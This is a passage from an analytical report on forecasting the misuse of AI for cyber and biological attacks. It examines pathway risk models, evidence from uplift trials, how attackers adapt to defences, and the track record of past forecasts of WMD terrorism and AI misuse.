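Data on individual steps are much scarcer. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little about their failures and that victims often keep quiet. Anterola and colleagues had to use their own judgement to divide the $500 billion global total among ten types of attack. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year, mostly through low-skill crimes such as phishing. The exact figure is very uncertain, but it stays above their $1 billion reference level even if the global total is only $100 billion. The model may therefore be accurate enough for a decision that depends only on whether the added harm exceeds $1 billion.

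Good data exist for only some of the parameters of a biological attack. Righetti could count people with relevant degrees and use natural epidemics to estimate deaths, but had little direct evidence for the steps in between. Estimates of PhDs' chance of success in a laboratory from three sources were 55–75%, 11% and 13%, and those for other graduates were 0–5%, 1% and 0.02%. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence on biological attacks too limited for a numerical estimate and used their model only to identify what was missing.

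Neither field has data for a new kind of attack. SaferAI's method compares each factor with its value before AI. If nobody attempted the attack before AI, the number of attackers starts at zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. So the modeller has to estimate the number of future attackers from scratch, as Righetti did. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

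### From test scores to real uplift

The weakest part of these models is the step from a test score to uplift. The risk depends on what people can do with an AI system, but a score measures what the system can do by itself under test conditions, and experts usually have to guess how the two are related.

The tests may not measure the right skill. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion, yet the largest increase in SaferAI's results was for phishing, which depends on deceiving people. A test can also become too easy. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, AI systems were solving about 93% of Cybench, which left little room to measure further progress. In biology, most tests cover knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for the physical stages of an attack.

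Randomised trials measure uplift more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the eight-week trial of 153 novices whose results the superforecasters and virologists had tried to predict. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete all three laboratory tasks than those with only the internet (5.2% against 6.6%). AI's high scores on a written virology test were therefore a poor guide to how much it would help novices in practice.

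With about 76 people in each group, the 95% range for AI's effect runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario. If the three tasks represented the whole process and every other parameter stayed the same, a 7-point gain for graduates would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.37%. The trial therefore narrows one of the model's most uncertain inputs, which no written test had done.

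The trial is a limited guide to the model because its three tasks are only part of making a virus and eight weeks may be too short. In the expert survey that Righetti used, about 85% of the predicted successes among graduates came from people who would keep trying for at least six months. AI might help such people in ways that an eight-week trial can't detect. It might also persuade people to continue when they would otherwise give up.

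The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result is much weaker evidence about the more capable models released since. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Unless researchers repeat such trials with newer models, forecasters will have to go back to guessing uplift from test scores.

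### Whether a detailed model beats a direct estimate

A sceptic could object that if experts have to guess every quantity in a pathway model, they might do just as well to guess the answer directly. Adding steps can even make the estimate worse. Suppose a forecaster's direct estimate is usually within a factor of 10 of the truth. A model that multiplies six independent, equally uncertain quantities does better only if the estimate of each is usually within a factor of about 2.6. Righetti's ranges for graduates' laboratory success and willingness to attack are far wider than that.

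Righetti asked the reviewers for an overall estimate after they had seen what their own parameters implied. Several gave estimates that differed from the model's result, but the group medians stayed close to it. This does not show that the model improved their judgement, because they had just seen that result and may have anchored on it. The 2025 biorisk panel's direct estimate of 0.3% does not settle the question either, because it covered all human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

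Murray and colleagues reply that a detailed model shows experts where they disagree. Two people who estimate the risk at 0.1% and 1% might agree about everything except how many people would attempt an attack. They would then know what to investigate, which they couldn't learn by comparing only their overall estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't change, its makers know to look for the mistake.

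The reply justifies building the models, but it doesn't show that their totals are more accurate than direct estimates. Nobody can check that for an AI-assisted epidemic, but researchers could check it for cybercrime. They could ask one group of forecasters to estimate next year's losses directly and another to estimate the separate factors, then compare both results with the actual losses.

Experts on these models have not settled how to judge them either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 report that followed a workshop of 22 experts, leaves open how detailed a model should be, how to measure its quality and who should build and maintain it. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already calls for developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and the workshop report found no consensus on what it means.

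## Why attackers' choices are the hardest term to forecast

A pathway model needs an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack and which target and method they will choose. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, because installing a backup doesn't change how the pump fails. An attacker may see the defences and choose another target, wait, or switch to a cheaper method. JASON gave this adaptation as one reason forecasting terrorism is harder than forecasting physical disasters.

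### How a defence moves an attack

Suppose a hospital group has two sites, North and South, and expects one ransomware attack next year. The attack would have a 50% chance of success at North and 40% at South, and a successful attack would cost the group $10 million. Every past attack was on North, so a forecaster is certain the next one will be too. The group can spend its security budget on North alone, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%, or on both sites, which cuts the chance to 25% at each.

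| Defence | Expected loss if the gang still attacks North | Expected loss if the gang attacks the weaker site |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $5 million |
| North only | $1 million | $4 million |
| Both sites | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Defending only North looks best if the probability of an attack there is fixed. But a gang that notices the new defences will move to South, and the group will lose $4 million on average instead of $1 million. The forecast would have been correct if the group had not acted on it.

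The gang might also leave both hospitals alone. Suppose it hopes for a ransom of $1 million and an attack costs it $300,000. With both sites defended, an attack has a 25% chance of success, so the expected ransom is $250,000 and a well-informed gang will look for another victim. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to $100,000, the hospitals are worth attacking again, even though the chance of success hasn't changed. Tests of whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss this effect.

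Existing models of AI misuse capture little of this switching. Murray and colleagues paired four of their nine cyber scenarios to explore whether AI lets attackers take on larger, better-defended targets. But each scenario fixes the attacker, target and method. If large companies improved their defences and gangs turned to small ones, an analyst would have to add the extra attacks on small companies to the model by hand.

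### The dispute over the US bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into stages and assigns a probability to each branch. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions as well as for chance events. DHS then ranked the agents by risk to help the government choose which defences to pay for.

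DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the review committee unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee's main objection was that terrorists watch American defences and adjust, so the probability that they choose a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also criticised DHS for reporting each agent's risk only as a share of the total, which hid how large the risks were.

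In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. DHS said one committee member had agreed at a meeting that analysts could do this. It also pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". A simpler decision analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree confirmed 75–80% of the ranking. The risk analysts DHS consulted thought that using expert probabilities for terrorists' decisions was reasonable, or at worst open to scientific debate.

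The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Barry Ezell, who had helped DHS with its reply, wrote with four co-authors in 2010 that conditional probabilities for terrorism were not fundamentally different from those for natural hazards. Brown, who had served on the National Research Council's committee, and Cox disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

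Some of their examples involve attackers who learn the defender's estimates. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, which makes the ranking wrong. An unsure attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking then turns out to be right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate. These examples are less relevant to the DHS assessment, whose results were classified, than to AI companies that publish which kinds of misuse their safeguards handle badly.

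Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. The attacker cares only about success and may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table shows the expected deaths based on these figures.

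| What the attacker can research | Defend against A | Defend against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker knows only the original odds will defend against B, which is the right choice in only the first of the three rows. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust decisions, which minimize the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might know. Here that means defending against both plans.

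Their figures don't support their further suggestion that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans. The attacker will sometimes learn that neither plan would work and give up, which reduces the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%. But every attempt then succeeds, compared with 60% of attempts without research, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An AI system that only helped attackers reject bad plans could therefore make successful attacks more common.

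Even good data on past attacks can mislead a defender. In another of their examples, 46% of type A attacks had succeeded but only 11% of type B, so the defender would protect against A. But elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If protecting against A pushed either group to B, that group's success rate would roughly double.

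Ezell and a colleague answered that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider knowledge that only the terrorists have. They also cited evidence that experts predict political events slightly worse than random guessing. This was less convincing, because the Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored did far better, though on more ordinary questions.

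DHS's best argument was against the committee's alternative models, which assumed that terrorists would choose the most damaging attack. DHS doubted that terrorists could identify that attack when the US government sometimes could not do so with its own modelling. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists expected, which DHS did not have. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by contrast, criticized DHS for paying too little attention to what was known about terrorists' intent. In its view, DHS's assessment gave no indication of how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

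Each side was right about a different use of the numbers. An experienced analyst's probability may be the best available forecast of what terrorists will do if defences don't change. But DHS wanted to use the assessment to choose new defences, and one probability can't show how terrorists would respond to them. The government kept using the assessment. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, mentions editions from 2010 and 2016 and finds that the research agenda at DHS's biodefence laboratory was based primarily on the assessment.

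### What the alternatives require

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several ways to make the attacker's choice an output of the model. The simplest is to redraw the event tree from the attacker's side. Wherever the terrorists face a decision, the model selects the branch with the highest expected damage. It treats American defences as uncertain events, because the terrorists don't know everything about them.

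Another method is a three-stage optimisation in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. The committee acknowledged that the method is very conservative, but noted that a defender who wants to minimise deaths will do better than the model predicts if the attacker has some other goal. That is true of expected deaths, but the defender could still waste money preparing for an attack that nobody would try.

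Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that the standard approach assumes each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, which attackers try to hide. A game can also have several equilibria, with no clear way to tell which one the attacker has in mind.

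Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, models the decision only from the defender's point of view. The defender expresses their uncertainty about the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs as probability distributions. A computer draws one possible attacker at random from those distributions, works out that attacker's best choice, and repeats this thousands of times. If an attack is the best choice in 30% of the draws, the defender assigns it a probability of 30%. The defender then picks the defence with the best expected result.

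For the two hospitals, suppose the only uncertainty is whether the gang will notice that North has better defences, and call the probability that it does *q*. The expected loss from defending only North is then

$4 million × q + $1 million × (1 − q) = $1 million + $3 million × q

This is below the $2.5 million expected from defending both sites only if *q* is below 50%. The forecaster who was certain of an attack on North had in effect assumed that *q* was zero. The group doesn't need to estimate *q* precisely, only to judge whether the gang is more likely than not to notice.

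| Method | What the analyst needs to know about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Event tree | How likely each choice is, from experts or past attacks |
| Attacker's decision tree | Goals, and beliefs about defences and outcomes |
| Three-stage optimisation | Resources and technical limits, assuming the attacker wants the most damage |
| Game theory | Exact goals and beliefs, which both sides are assumed to know |
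| Adversarial risk analysis | A probability distribution over goals, beliefs and ways of deciding |

Adversarial risk analysis can also model an attacker who tries to predict a defender who is predicting the attacker. Each extra level of prediction requires more guesses. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond the second level, and they suggest stopping when the analyst has no more information to add.

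DHS's complaint about missing data applies here too, because the analyst has to guess the attacker's goals and beliefs instead of guessing the choice directly. This is still an improvement for comparing defences, because the analyst can use the same guesses about a gang's goals to predict its response to each defence. If the guesses are too uncertain to favour any defence, a robust choice like the one Brown and Cox recommend is safer.

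### "The capability exists, so misuse will follow"

People who warn about AI often go straight from what a model can do to what attackers will do with it. The full argument needs six premises:

1. An AI system can do something that an attack requires.
2. People who might attack can get access to the system.
3. It helps them more than the other tools they could use.
4. They have everything else that the attack needs.
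5. Some of them want the result and prefer this method to the alternatives.
6. There are enough such people, or enough attempts, for at least one to succeed.

Tests of AI models can establish the first premise and, if they include a comparison with other tools, part of the third, but the rest depends on people. Suppose *N* people could carry out an attack and each independently has a probability *p* of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. An attempt is almost certain with a million capable people and a *p* of 1 in 100,000, but the chance is 0.1% with 1,000 capable people and a *p* of 1 in a million. So even when the same model can help with two kinds of attack, inferring use from capability can be sound for one and very weak for the other.

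### How terrorists and criminals adopt technology

Terrorists have mostly kept to guns and bombs, which they know how to get and use. A group with few trained members and little money loses a lot if an unfamiliar weapon fails. When groups have adopted new technology, it has often been something they could buy ready-made. Islamic State fitted consumer drones with small explosives in Iraq and Syria. AI chatbots are also cheap and easy to use, so the former Boko Haram members' account of their group's early use of AI fits this pattern. But a group may use AI to plan a bombing, so its use of a chatbot is little evidence that it will try a biological weapon.

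Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known exception to attackers' preference for familiar weapons. It had ample money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult rushed that attack because it expected a police raid.

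Aum's history supports the fifth premise because it shows that a well-funded group can want indiscriminate killing and choose exotic weapons for it. It counts against the fourth because money and degrees were not enough. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down. The cult also substituted other weapons when its biological ones failed, so a forecast limited to biological attacks would have missed the deaths it caused.

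Aum is only one case, and its lesson may apply less if AI helps people find their mistakes. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory suggests that mid-2025 models did little to replace tacit skill. But Aum's scientists were not novices, and newer models may help more.

Criminals have a simpler motive, which is profit. A fraudster who earns more with a cloned voice than with an ordinary phone call has reason to keep using it, and competitors have reason to copy the method. Ransomware developers rent their software to people who could not have written it, so one skilled person can equip hundreds of unskilled ones. Tacit skill is a much weaker barrier when someone can package the result and sell it. Profit also explains why criminals ignore many impressive techniques. If stolen passwords still work, a gang has little reason to pay for an AI system that finds new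 software flaws.

### When the inference is strong

Capability is a good predictor of misuse when an attack is cheap, repeatable, profitable and unlikely to lead to arrest. Repetition is especially important because an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts, and the attacker can learn from the failures. Phishing, voice-cloning fraud and ransomware meet most of these conditions, and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is consistent with this. State espionage often meets the conditions too, except that the attackers seek intelligence instead of profit, and they have little fear of arrest.

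Attackers' ability to cause harm is weak evidence that they will try when an attempt is expensive, failure exposes them, nobody profits and a familiar weapon would serve the same purpose. An AI-assisted epidemic fits this description. Attackers might also infect themselves or the people they claim to fight for. These are reasons to expect few attempts, but the risk isn't negligible, because a single success could kill millions.

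Many cases fall in between. An attack on a power grid may bring no profit and require months of work, but a state preparing for war could still want to be able to carry one out. In these cases, a forecaster should estimate the willingness of each type of attacker separately, because an average across criminals, terrorists and states would not accurately describe any of them.

### Open-weight models and resold access

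People can use an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Resellers sell access to closed models through stolen, shared or falsely registered accounts, including to people the company would have refused. Open-weight models and resellers both make the second premise easier to satisfy and increase the number of possible attackers, but neither shows how many of the new users want to hurt anyone.

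People who become able to attack with AI's help may be less likely, on average, to try than people who were already able. In Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers, AI help raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. If each group's willingness to attack stays the same, the risk rises only about four and a half times, because most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti judged less likely to try. That judgement could be wrong, and counting the people with access to a model would not correct it.

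Download figures are weak evidence of intent to misuse a model because almost all users have legitimate purposes. A market for resold accounts shows demand for access, but many buyers may only want a discount or live in a country where the company does not sell its service. Evidence that buyers pay extra for a model without safeguards would be stronger, though some could be researchers or people who dislike refusals.

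Downloaded models and resold accounts also hide information that forecasters could use. A company that runs its own model can see when somebody repeatedly asks for help with an attack. If that person switches to a downloaded model, the company's count of suspicious requests falls even though the person is just as dangerous. With a resold account, the company still sees the requests, but it may count fifty customers as one person or one persistent attacker as several. Police investigations, seized devices and criminals' own messages can reveal more about what people intended, but usually only after they have acted.

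## How warnings of mass-casualty terrorism have fared

Attackers' choices are hard to forecast, but people have made numerical forecasts of attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and the deadlines for several well-known ones have passed. These are the closest precedent for forecasts of severe AI misuse, because the forecasters had very few past attacks to work from.

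### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their estimates of how likely four kinds of attack were to occur somewhere in the world within ten years. The nuclear question included attacks by governments, while the other three covered only attacks by terrorists.

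| Attack | Average | Median | Most extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% | One expert said 0%, four said 100% |
| Major biological attack with "numerous fatalities" | 32.6% | 20% | Three said less than 4%, four said 97% or more |
| Major chemical attack with "numerous fatalities" | 30.5% | 15% | Three said 0%, three said 100% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 39.8% | 40% | Nine said 3% or less, nine said 80% or more |

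Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. By their count, none of these attacks had happened by 2024. They also noticed unusually many answers between 50% and 59%. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of 79 experts gave such an answer, compared with one in the forties and one in the sixties. Most of the 13 probably said exactly 50%, which people often use to mean that they don't know. Leaving out these 13 answers would lower the average only from 29% to about 25%, so they explain little of why it was high.

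### What the outcome proves

The four experts who were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years were wrong. The average estimates are harder to judge, because an event with a 30% chance fails to happen seven times in ten. If the four questions were independent, the averages implied a chance of 0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602, or about 20%, that none of the attacks would happen. A sceptic who gave each attack a 2% chance would have put that probability at 92%. The likelihood ratio of 4.6 in the sceptic's favour is evidence that the experts overestimated the danger, but an outcome with a one-in-five chance is too common to refute their estimates.

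Correlation between the questions weakens the test further. A terrorist group with money, a safe base and a wish to kill indiscriminately would make every kind of terrorist attack more likely. In the extreme case, where the other attacks could happen only if a radiological attack also happened, the averages imply a 60% chance of no attack, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6. Lugar acknowledged that the risks were not independent and put the combined ten-year risk at "as much as 70%", which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. Booker and colleagues could not work out how he had reached that figure.

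The longer record is stronger evidence against the experts' estimates. If the same risks had applied for a second decade, the chance of 20 years with no attack would have been about 4% if the questions were independent and 36% in the extreme case. But the experts gave estimates only for the first ten years.

Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictions poor, but one of their comparisons treats only answers of 0% as correct. An expert who answered 5% was not wrong just because nothing happened.

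### Chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria

The count of zero depends on how one reads the chemical question, in which Lugar did not say how many deaths were "numerous" or whether the chemical had to cause them. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off a series of truck bombs loaded with chlorine. Some of these bombings killed more than a dozen people, but the gas mostly made people ill, and the explosions appear to have caused nearly all the deaths.

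Two other cases are easier to exclude. Islamic State used mustard agent in Syria and Iraq in August 2015, but those attacks killed few people and came just after the ten years had ended. The 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds, but most investigators blame the Syrian government, so it was not a terrorist attack. A forecast of misuse that includes states would still have to count an attack like it.

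With only four questions, whether the chlorine bombings count affects how accurate the forecasts look. The experts' averages add up to 1.3, which implied that one or two of the four kinds of attack would happen. If the chlorine bombings count, one did, and the averages look reasonable. Booker and colleagues' reading is probably closer to what the experts had in mind, since "major chemical weapons terrorist attack" suggests a weapon that kills by poisoning, but a clear threshold in the question would have settled the matter.

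### The 2008 commission

In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, created by the US Congress, published a more confident forecast in *World at Risk*. It wrote that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The director of national intelligence endorsed the forecast within a month.

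The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the commission had not tried, in more than 100 pages, to explain how it reached this figure. A report card by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) later gave four reasons: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, their networks had the reach and organisation to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons to think that the risk was rising, but they don't show that it was above 50% rather than, say, 5%.

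It was also unclear what would count as an attack. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports an interview in which Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, said the forecast relied on a government estimate under which an attack could be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. A year later the report card predicted an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". In 2013 Americans sent letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other politicians, but nobody died. Those letters might almost fulfil the forecast on its loosest reading, but they would not count as the kind of attack the report card described.

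The forecast was not independent of Lugar's survey either, because Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had answered the survey and sat on the commission. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist John Mueller on Allison's earlier warnings. In 1995 Allison wrote that, without a determined programme of action, there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before 2000. In 2004 he called a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade more likely than not, and in 2006 he repeated the forecast without shortening the period. A forecaster who keeps moving the deadline can avoid ever admitting a mistake.

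### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet that one episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400. The two gave their reasons in a joint article (Rees, 2021, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). Rees argued that rare, extreme events dominate the risk, so years of steady progress can give false comfort. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also thought that an extreme, specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen by a given date.

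COVID-19 then killed millions. The bet excluded natural pandemics, but a laboratory leak would have counted as "bioerror". When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence. They later adopted the terms of a question about the virus's origin on the forecasting site Metaculus. Pinker wrote in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that he had won on those terms but that this did not resolve the scientific question. The science writer Matt Ridley had argued that the wrong man was likely to win.

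The scientific evidence favours Pinker but is not conclusive. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, advisers to the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that they could not be certain.

The dispute has little bearing on misuse, because a laboratory leak would have been an accident. If the bet had covered only bioterrorism, Pinker would clearly have won. Rees and Pinker made the bet harder to settle, and less informative about either risk, by combining terrorism and accidents.

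### Why the estimates were high

People who expect disaster are more likely to become experts on it. Michael Krepon, one of Lugar's 85 experts, explained the survey's pessimism in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) by quoting the political scientist Richard Betts, who had said that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it". Lugar and his staff also chose experts they already knew. Almost all of them answered almost every question, although, as Booker and colleagues point out, none could have been an expert on everything from nuclear smuggling to disease.

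Advocacy probably influenced how Lugar presented the results. He had co-written the law that funded the securing and destruction of Soviet weapons, and 79% of the experts he surveyed thought their own country spent too little on such work, while none thought it spent too much. A former aide told Booker and colleagues that the survey team emphasised the percentages because they would attract the press. The experts are less likely to have exaggerated to gain attention, since Lugar promised not to attribute individual answers to them.

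Vivid scenarios may also have raised the estimates. The experts answered about three years after the September 2001 attacks, and asking about each weapon separately can inflate the total, as asking about each route to a hospital shutdown separately does.

Officials also have reason to fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm. If a missed attack would hurt an official's career 20 times as much as an unnecessary warning, the official gains from warning whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A warning at 5% may also be good policy if the attack would be terrible and precautions are cheap. The forecast becomes misleading only if the official calls the attack "likely" so that people will listen. The evidence that officials face such lopsided blame is mixed. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) complained that the official inquiry into September 11 had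 blamed "no one and everyone".

These explanations overlap, and the survey can't show how much each contributed. Lugar's office did not release the individual answers, so researchers can't check whether, for example, biologists gave lower estimates for biological attacks than diplomats did.

### False alarms and warnings that worked

A warning can turn out wrong because it prompted people to prevent the attack. The commission could defend its forecast this way, because the forecast applied only if the world failed to act decisively. Its own report card weakens that defence. In January 2010 the chair and vice chair gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, and said that the overall risk had continued to grow. But they also credited the government with some progress on preventing attacks, so the defence is still possible.

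Prevention is a weaker defence for Lugar's experts. He asked for the probability of an attack, with no condition attached, so their answers should already have allowed for the prevention they expected. Prevention would excuse their overestimate only if it worked better than they foresaw. The survey itself probably didn't cause any such improvement. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, most of them uncritically, but none was an official policy document, and they found little evidence that the survey had changed anyone's mind.

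The best evidence that a warning worked would be a failed attempt. If new safeguards stopped terrorists from getting a weapon, court cases, captured documents or defectors should eventually reveal some people who tried and were stopped by them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators would have a 60% chance of finding such a case within ten years if the warning had worked, and a 10% chance if it was a false alarm. Finding one would favour the warning by 6 to 1. Finding none would favour a false alarm by only 9 to 4, because good safeguards may also deter people from trying.

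Comparing places that took precautions with places that did not can also help show whether a threat was exaggerated or averted. Pinker lists the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, among doomsday predictions that proved false. Programmers had spent years fixing the problem, so the lack of disasters doesn't by itself show that they were wrong to worry. Countries that did much less also had few serious failures, which is stronger evidence, although they may have benefited from software that others had repaired. For terrorism, an analyst could compare laboratories or ports that tightened security with similar ones that did not. If thieves and smugglers left both alone, the better explanation is that few attackers were interested. If they moved to the unprotected sites, the threat was real and the safeguards had displaced it.

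Safeguards also can't explain why no attacks happened before the safeguards took effect. A government that wants to know whether its warning worked should therefore record in advance what it expects to happen without new safeguards, and which attempts it expects the safeguards to stop.

### Attacks that almost nobody foresaw

Forecasters have also failed to warn of real threats. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and killed at least seven people. Police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. American intelligence agencies had not identified the cult as a threat, even though it had bought equipment and looked for weapons abroad.

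Before September 2001, US intelligence agencies knew that al-Qaeda wanted to attack inside the United States, but they did not anticipate the use of airliners as weapons, discover the plot or find the people involved. According to Clauset and Woodard's power-law estimates, an attack that large was not a statistical outlier.

These two failures don't cancel out the false alarms or show that analysts should have believed every warning. People remember Aum because it attacked, and forget the many other groups that had money and strange beliefs but did not attack. Suppose one such group in 1,000 is planning mass murder, and a screening method catches 90% of the dangerous groups but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the groups it flags would be dangerous, and it would still miss one dangerous group in ten.

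Forecasts that focus on exotic weapons can also miss mass killings by other means. In June 2014, within the ten years Lugar's experts were considering, Islamic State murdered as many as 1,700 captured Iraqi cadets and recruits at Camp Speicher, mostly with guns. In October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel with conventional weapons. Neither attack would have counted under any of Lugar's four questions, but both would have counted under a question about whether terrorists would kill at least 1,000 people in one attack by any method.

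## How forecasts of AI misuse have fared since 2018

Few of the best-known forecasts of AI misuse included all three of a probability, a deadline and a way to measure the outcome. This makes them hard to check, even though most kinds of AI misuse are far more common than nuclear or biological terrorism, which should make forecasts of them easier to check. Some forecasts also got the direction right but the timing wrong, so direction and timing need separate grades.

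### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack people. It considered only technology that existed in some form or was plausible within five years, so early 2023 is a natural date for grading its forecasts. It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, and make new ones possible.

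They gave no probabilities and wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". They also expected these changes only if people did not develop adequate defences, so, like the 2008 commission, they could credit prevention for any attack that never came. Their scenarios can still be compared with later events.

| Scenario in the 2018 report | By early 2023 | By late 2026 |
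|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with a cloned voice | An insurer blamed one for a theft of about €220,000 in 2019 | Common in fraud |
| Fabricated video of a state leader | A crude fake in March 2022 showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender | Many cases |
| Phishing messages that AI tailors to each victim | Few documented cases | Common |
| Gangs using AI to find new software flaws | No documented case | Google found exploit code that it believed AI had helped an attacker develop |
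| A cleaning robot that recognises a minister and explodes | No known case | No known case |

The forecasts were mostly right about the direction of AI misuse. Their timing was least accurate for hacking, where good evidence of attackers using AI in this way appeared about three years after the five-year window closed. The 2019 theft is only a suspected case of voice cloning, because the evidence was the victim's account and the insurer's judgement.

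Brundage and colleagues foresaw realistic fake video, but their scenario involved politicians. Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company, found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could find online in 2019 were pornographic, according to Fortune (2019). A government that had prepared only for fake speeches would have missed most of the harm.

The 2018 report also cites a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Each of them could have thought this only slightly more likely than not, so the 62% is not an estimate of its probability. The forecast was also nearly impossible to check. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, but noted that investigators may be unable to tell such attacks from those that use human labour or simple automation.

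### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months and looked for misuse before each step. In August OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the second-largest version could change its plans, and predicted that the problems with large models would grow.

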